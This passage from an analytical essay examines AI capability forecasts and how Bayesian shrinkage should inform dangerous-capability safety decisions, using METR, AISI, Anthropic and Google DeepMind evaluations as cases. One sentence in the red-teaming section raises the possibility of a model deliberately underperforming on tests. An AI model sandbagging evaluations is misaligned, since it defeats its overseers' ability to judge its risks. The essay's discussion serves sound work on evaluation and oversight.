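Suppose instead that the earlier forecast centred on 1.2, with a 4% chance of 1.7 or more, and that METR's estimate has a standard error of about 25%. The earlier forecast then gets 61% of the weight (B = 0.61), and the shrunken estimate is about 1.4, which would justify a smaller revision. But the earlier forecast had just missed badly, in the same direction as most other forecasts that year, so giving it that much weight is hard to defend.

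### A slowdown that has not come

The early-2026 forecast was that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, probably to a doubling every 7 months. It was based on the limits to expanding reinforcement learning, not on the idea that the recent faster growth was luck. METR's November estimate shows no sign of the slowdown, though it could still come in 2027.

Another common argument for a slowdown has weakened. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) lists as one of the year's surprises that giving models more computing power per answer had contributed less to recent progress than people believed. If it had been the main cause, rising costs would probably have slowed growth sooner. Wiblin had been finishing a piece on why people were moving their AGI forecasts later when the evidence changed.

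*You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* argues that METR's intervals are too wide to show trends over short periods. It notes that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was obviously better. Overlap is a poor test of whether two models differ, but the warning is fair for trends measured over a few months of releases.

A full year of data would be more informative. Six releases spread over 2027 would give the slope a standard error of about 0.6 doublings a year, which should be small enough to distinguish the recent rate of 3.3 from the long-run rate of 1.7.

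### Benchmark tasks and workplace tasks

All of these forecasts concern benchmarks. Naam's comparison with internal data from OpenAI and Google gives far shorter horizons for work inside those companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated benchmark horizon for 1 September 2026 was 26.7 hours. Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes for OpenAI's work and 9 minutes for Google's, so the benchmark horizon was 133 times as long as OpenAI's and 177 times as long as Google's.

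Part of this gap comes from comparing different sets of models. When Naam compares the same models on both sides, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. The 26.7 hours is also an estimate converted from ECI scores, not a measured time horizon. Reaching it by September from METR's 3 hours 6 minutes in May would take a doubling every five or six weeks. Doubling every 3.6 months, METR's rate, would have given about 6 or 7 hours. The conversion probably overstates what METR would have measured, and more shrinkage in the regression behind it might have helped.

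A large gap would remain, and the 80% threshold makes it look larger. Some workplace requests fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as being unclear or impossible with the tools available. If 15% of requests fail this way, a model needs a 94% success rate on the others to reach 80% overall. With the slope METR found for Opus 4.6, that cuts the 80% horizon by a factor of about 10. At 17 or 18%, the factor is about 33, and at 20%, no task is short enough for the model to reach the threshold. Naam discusses impossible tasks as one objection. Other objections are that the ECI may be the wrong measure and that Anthropic, which has published less internal data, may be far ahead.

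Changing the standard of success can have a similar effect. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog describes a METR study in which software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that had passed automatic tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon fell from about 50 minutes under automatic grading to about 8 minutes under the maintainers' review.

Shrinkage can't fix errors of this kind. An estimate of workplace performance has two sources of error:

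workplace error = luck in the benchmark result + gap between benchmark and workplace

The shrinkage factor B depends on V, which measures only luck. As developers add benchmark tasks, V and B approach zero and the estimate approaches the true benchmark score, but the entire gap remains. Other models' benchmark results don't help either, because they have much the same gap.

In the eight-model example, suppose every model's success rate is 20 points lower in the workplace than on the benchmark. Shrinkage lowers the top model's score by 9 points to correct for probable luck, giving a plug-in estimate of about 67%. It doesn't correct for the 20-point gap, so the best estimate of the model's workplace rate is about 47%.

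The benchmark also measures something narrower than many readers assume. METR stresses that a time horizon is how much human labour an AI can replace with a 50% success rate, not how long the AI can work on its own. Benchmarks also favour tasks that a computer can mark, which excludes much office work.

The only way to estimate the gap is to measure performance on workplace tasks. Shrinkage becomes useful again once several companies have done so, because an analyst can estimate each company's gap and pull that estimate toward the average. Naam has two companies, and the ratios of 33 and 41 both rely on the same conversion from ECI scores, so their similarity doesn't show that the gap is the same everywhere.

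### The cases compared

| Forecast or estimate | Data behind it | Outcome | Main cause of the error | Would more shrinkage have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS gains of 10 to 15 points | Small mathematics tests, including 30-question AIME | 0.2 to 2.6 points on AIME 2024 | Probably differences in set-up | Only if V included set-up |
| Opus 4.6 horizon of 8.7 hours | Four scores and eight earlier models | 12 hours, or 8.3 with a common slope | Few scores, possibly selected | Yes for benchmark difficulties, probably not for the horizon |
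| 12.7% on MATH by June 2022 | A best score of 6.9% and forecasters' judgment | 50.3% | Real jump, and a prior that was too narrow | No |
| Expert panel's 80% horizon of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026 | METR's trend and a 1.5-hour baseline | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Target too slow | No |
| Cotra's 50% horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026 | METR's trend and a noisy 5-hour baseline | Too low by early March | Target too slow, and a noisy baseline | No |
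| AI 2027's 4.5-month doubling time, possibly shortening | 11 models | Close to METR's 80% horizon in May 2026; the 2027 milestones are still open | Unknown curve shape, and a bug | No for the slope so far |
| Return to a 7-month doubling time in 2026 or 2027 | Limits on computing power | 3.6 months in November 2026; 2027 still open | Slowdown late or absent | No, it already assumed the slow rate |
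| 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026 | ECI scores converted to horizons | About 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 inside Google | Different tasks and models, and the conversion | Slightly, for the conversion only |

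## Should a dangerous-capability score be shrunk before a decision?

Evaluators should not shrink a dangerous-capability score and then simply compare it with a safety threshold. Shrinkage reduces average squared error over a group of models, and a score that is 10 points too low adds as much squared error as one that is 10 points too high. But a safety test is meant to find the one model that differs from the rest, and missing that model could do far more harm than a false alarm.

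Results from earlier models still help an analyst estimate how likely a new model is to be dangerous. The decision can then depend on that probability and on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### Six passes out of ten

Suppose a model passes 6 of 10 hazardous-capability tasks, and its developer wants stronger safeguards for any model with a true success rate above 50%. With a flat prior, the updated distribution for the true rate is Beta(7, 5). Its mean is 58%, and the chance that the true rate is above 50% is about 73%.

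Suppose earlier, weaker models passed about 20% of these tasks, so another analyst uses a Beta(2, 8) prior, which is equivalent to adding ten tasks with two passes. The updated distribution is then Beta(8, 12). The estimate falls to 40%, and the chance that the true pass rate is above 50% falls to about 18%.

Anyone who looked only at the 40% would leave the safeguards alone. But suppose a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm. If a false alarm costs 1 unit, doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.18 × 10 = 1.8 units, while acting has an expected cost of 0.82. Acting is better whenever

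chance that the model is dangerous > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

which is 1/11 here, or about 9%. Both priors therefore justify stronger safeguards. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the same rule for red-team evaluations, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output.

The two priors don't agree for every result.

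| Tasks passed (of 10) | Flat prior: estimate | Flat prior: chance above 50% | Beta(2, 8): estimate | Beta(2, 8): chance above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 3% | 20% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 33% | 11% | 25% | 1% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 35% | 8% |
| 6 | 58% | 73% | 40% | 18% |
| 8 | 75% | 97% | 50% | 50% |

Three passes are enough to justify action under the flat prior, but Beta(2, 8) requires six, so the decision depends on the prior when there are three, four or five passes.

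A stronger prior can change the decision even at six passes. Beta(4, 16) has the same 20% average as Beta(2, 8) but counts as 20 tasks instead of ten. With this prior, six passes give only a 3% chance that the true rate is above 50%, which justifies action only if a miss is more than about 32 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio isn't extreme for a catastrophic risk. Kaur's example uses a ratio of 100, which lowers the probability needed to justify action to about 1%.

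Comparing the shrunken score with a lower threshold doesn't help, because the right threshold depends on the length of the test. A model that passed 42 of 100 tasks would also have an estimate of 40% under the Beta(2, 8) prior, but the chance that its true rate is above 50% would be only about 2%.

If a decision-maker needs a single number, the mean is the wrong one when underestimation is this much worse than overestimation. If each point of underestimation is ten times as bad as each point of overestimation, the best estimate is the 91st percentile of the updated distribution, which is about 55% for the model with six passes.

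### No passes at all

A test with few tasks reveals little about a model's success rate, even if the model fails all of them. If the true success rate is p, the chance of failing all of n independent tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is an approximate 95% upper limit on the success rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication in a sample of more than 30 patients. With ten tasks the exact limit is 26%, so a model that fails all ten might still succeed on one in four similar tasks.

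A low prior makes the model look much safer on the same result. Suppose earlier models almost never passed, and the analyst uses a Beta(1, 99) prior, which has a mean of 1%. The 95th percentile for the success rate is 3.0% before the test and 2.7% after ten failures. Without the prior, the model would have to fail 109 times in a row to give a limit that low. Nearly all the reassurance comes from the old models, but a reader who saw only the 2.7% would think it came from extensive testing of the new one.

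When no trial succeeds, even supposedly neutral priors can give very different results. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, compared priors symmetric around a 50% success rate. After ten trials without a success, the 95th percentile of the posterior distribution for that rate ranged from almost zero to 24%, depending on the prior.

Winkler and colleagues also warn that an upper limit isn't always the cautious choice. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening program, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her estimated chance of having the disorder was 1.8% using the rule of three's upper limit as the false-positive rate, but 5.3% using the average of the updated distribution. Likewise, a safety team that assumed a high false-alarm rate to be careful would underestimate how worrying a positive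 result is.

Kaur separates the evidence in a result from the prior. For n failures in a row, the odds that a model is dangerous change by a factor of

((1 − success rate if dangerous) / (1 − success rate if acceptable))ⁿ

Ten tasks can be a good test for a common behavior but nearly useless for a rare one. If a dangerous model would pass 50% of tasks and an acceptable one 20%, failing all ten cuts the odds that a model is dangerous by a factor of about 110. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, failing all ten cuts the odds by only 5%. Even with 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench benchmark, a model that produces harmful output 0.1% of the time has a 59% chance of producing none.

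These calculations assume independent trials. If an expert sends a hundred prompts and adapts each one to the last answer, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. One campaign can still be informative if the expert would usually succeed against a dangerous model and usually fail against an acceptable one. If those success rates are 90% and 10%, a single failed campaign cuts the odds of danger by a factor of nine, but if they are 90% and 85%, it cuts the odds by only a third. Evaluators can measure the success rate against dangerous models by trying the same procedure on a model known to have the capability, though this will overstate how much a failure lowers the odds if the new model deliberately underperforms on tests.

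A null result can also go out of date quickly. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model completed a simulated attack on one network in 3 of 10 attempts and never completed an attack on a second. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on the first network and 3 of 10 on the second. Some of the change could be luck. If the first version also had ten attempts at the second network and was equally capable, all three successes there would go to the newer version about one time in ten.

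The institute concluded from the first three successes that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. It was right not to wait for a success rate above 50%, because an attacker can try again. If attempts are independent, a 30% success rate gives an 83% chance of at least one success in five attempts. If shrinkage lowered the rate to 15%, the chance would still be 56%.

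### Shrinking exceptional models less

Evaluators can limit the error that shrinkage adds to an exceptional model's score by capping how far the score can move, as in the limited translation estimator that helped with Roberto Clemente's batting average. For a group of 18 players, Efron and Morris calculated that full shrinkage could raise the expected squared error for one player to 4.60 times that of the raw average. A cap of 0.68 standard errors lowered this worst case to 1.52 times and kept 80% of the reduction in total error.

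The same cap raises the estimate for the model with six passes from 40% to about 49%. But it limits shrinkage whether a high score reflects luck or real ability. It also produces only a point estimate, so anyone who compared 49% with the 50% threshold would still take no action.

Heavy-tailed priors, which leave more probability for extreme values, do produce a full distribution. For scores with normal noise, analysts often use Student's t distribution. For pass-or-fail tasks, a simple equivalent is a mixture with 90% of the weight on Beta(2, 8) and 10% on a flat prior, in case the new model isn't exchangeable with the old ones. Six passes are more likely under the flat prior, so its weight rises to 29%. The estimated pass rate is then 45%, and there is a 34% chance that the true rate is above 50%.

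After nine passes the flat prior's weight rises to 92%, and the estimate is 81%, compared with 55% under Beta(2, 8) alone. Shrinkage therefore weakens when a result is very surprising. However, the analyst has to choose the 10% mostly by judgment, since a few generations of models are too few to estimate how often large jumps happen. A higher value than 10% also leads to more false alarms from lucky results.

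The prior can also include expected progress. If the trend in earlier releases predicts a 40% success rate for the new model, a prior with the same weight as before is Beta(4, 6). After six passes in ten attempts, the estimate and the chance of a true rate above 50% are both 50%. But this prior relies on extrapolation, and recent forecasts have mostly been too low, so it may still make the estimate too low. If progress stalls, the same prior will cause false alarms.

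A longer test makes the choice of prior less important. If the model passed 60 of 100 tasks, the flat prior would give an estimate of 60% and a 98% chance that the true rate is above 50%, while Beta(2, 8) would give 56% and 91%. Extra tasks are most useful when their difficulty is near the level that matters for the decision. METR had too few such tasks, which is why its interval for Mythos Preview's time horizon was so wide.

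No test can give a reliable decision for a model exactly at the threshold. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026), a study of manufacturing, shows that the chance of approval tends to 50% in that case. Longer tests also take time that developers may not have before a release. According to the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, automated tests take a few days, and the most intensive tests, which can include trials with human participants, take several weeks.

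The institute saves time by running the intensive tests only when quicker ones produce concerning or surprising results. This is reasonable, but it can introduce a bias if evaluators let the second result replace the first. Suppose each round independently gives the wrong verdict 20% of the time. If evaluators retest only the models that look dangerous, and act only if the second round also finds danger, false alarms fall from 20% to 4%, but misses rise from 20% to 36%. Combining the data from both rounds preserves the evidence from the first, although models that wrongly passed the quick test are still not retested.

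Evaluators should report the raw result next to the shrunken one, whatever prior they use. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports both for a laboratory trial with 153 novices. Of the 77 people with access to AI models, 4 completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet. The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. A hierarchical model that partially pooled the results of five tasks gave a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% chance that AI helped.

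Partial pooling made this result more worrying, because the AI group did better on four of the five tasks. But Hong and colleagues chose the pooled analysis after the trial, and readers can quote whichever of the two figures suits them. Evaluators can reduce this problem by fixing the prior and the cost ratio before testing.

### Decisions based on small samples

In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Graders gave the internet-only group an average score of 25% ± 13%, compared with 63% ± 13% for the group using Claude Opus 4 and 42% ± 11% for the group using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. The uplift, or ratio to the internet-only score, was 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4.

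Anthropic had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out a need for its stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. It released Opus 4 under ASL-3 and Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

Anthropic's description of the trial doesn't define the ± figures. The next table shows a rough calculation for three possible meanings, assuming nine people per group, a flat prior and normal errors in the logarithm of the uplift.

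| Meaning of ± | Opus 4: 95% interval for uplift | Opus 4: chance above 2.8 | Sonnet 4: chance above 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation between people | 1.8 to 3.6 | 29% | 0.5% |
| 95% margin of error | 1.4 to 4.4 | 36% | 5% |
| Standard error | 0.8 to 7.6 | 43% | 20% |

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the stricter protections were justified for Opus 4 under all three meanings, even though its measured uplift was below the limit. For Sonnet 4, the answer depends on which meaning is used, since a 20% chance would also have justified them. Anthropic also had other evidence, including findings from expert testers, who noted substantially increased risk with Opus 4 in some areas but not enough improvement with Sonnet 4 to increase harm.

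Shrinkage could have reversed the decision about Opus 4. Sonnet 4 and the earlier Sonnet 3.7 had uplifts of 1.70 and 1.53. Moving Opus 4's result halfway toward their average on a log scale gives an uplift of about 2.0 and reduces the chance of exceeding 2.8 to between 1% and 20%. But Opus 4 was larger and more capable, so we had good reason to expect a higher uplift. Two models are also too few to show that halfway is the right amount.

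Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) also drew conclusions from small samples. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, and this put it above an early-warning threshold. It solved none of 13 new, more realistic challenges, which Google DeepMind took as confirmation that it was below the critical level.

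"Confirmation" seems too strong a word for 13 failures, because the model could still be able to solve up to 21% of similar challenges (the 95% upper limit). Google DeepMind made at least ten attempts at each challenge, so bad luck on single attempts is unlikely to explain the failures, but more attempts don't make up for having few challenges. The decision was still cautious, because Google DeepMind kept its cybersecurity safeguards in place.

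Some decisions rely on opinions instead of test scores. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's judgment that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer employees could choose was a chance below 50%, which is too broad to be of much use if a 9% chance is enough to justify action. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%".

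Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with those five and reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold, although one of them never answered the question directly. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but rechecking only the worrying answers can create the same bias as retesting only the worrying models. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it called the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate and relied mainly on its own tests and the model's months of public use.

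Both developers have since started to rely less on a single cut-off. Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" to its framework in April 2026. Anthropic's February 2026 policy emphasizes binary thresholds less and overall risk more, according to *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on the policy. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for help with novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". An explicit probability would have been more useful to readers, because they could have weighed it against their own view of the consequences.
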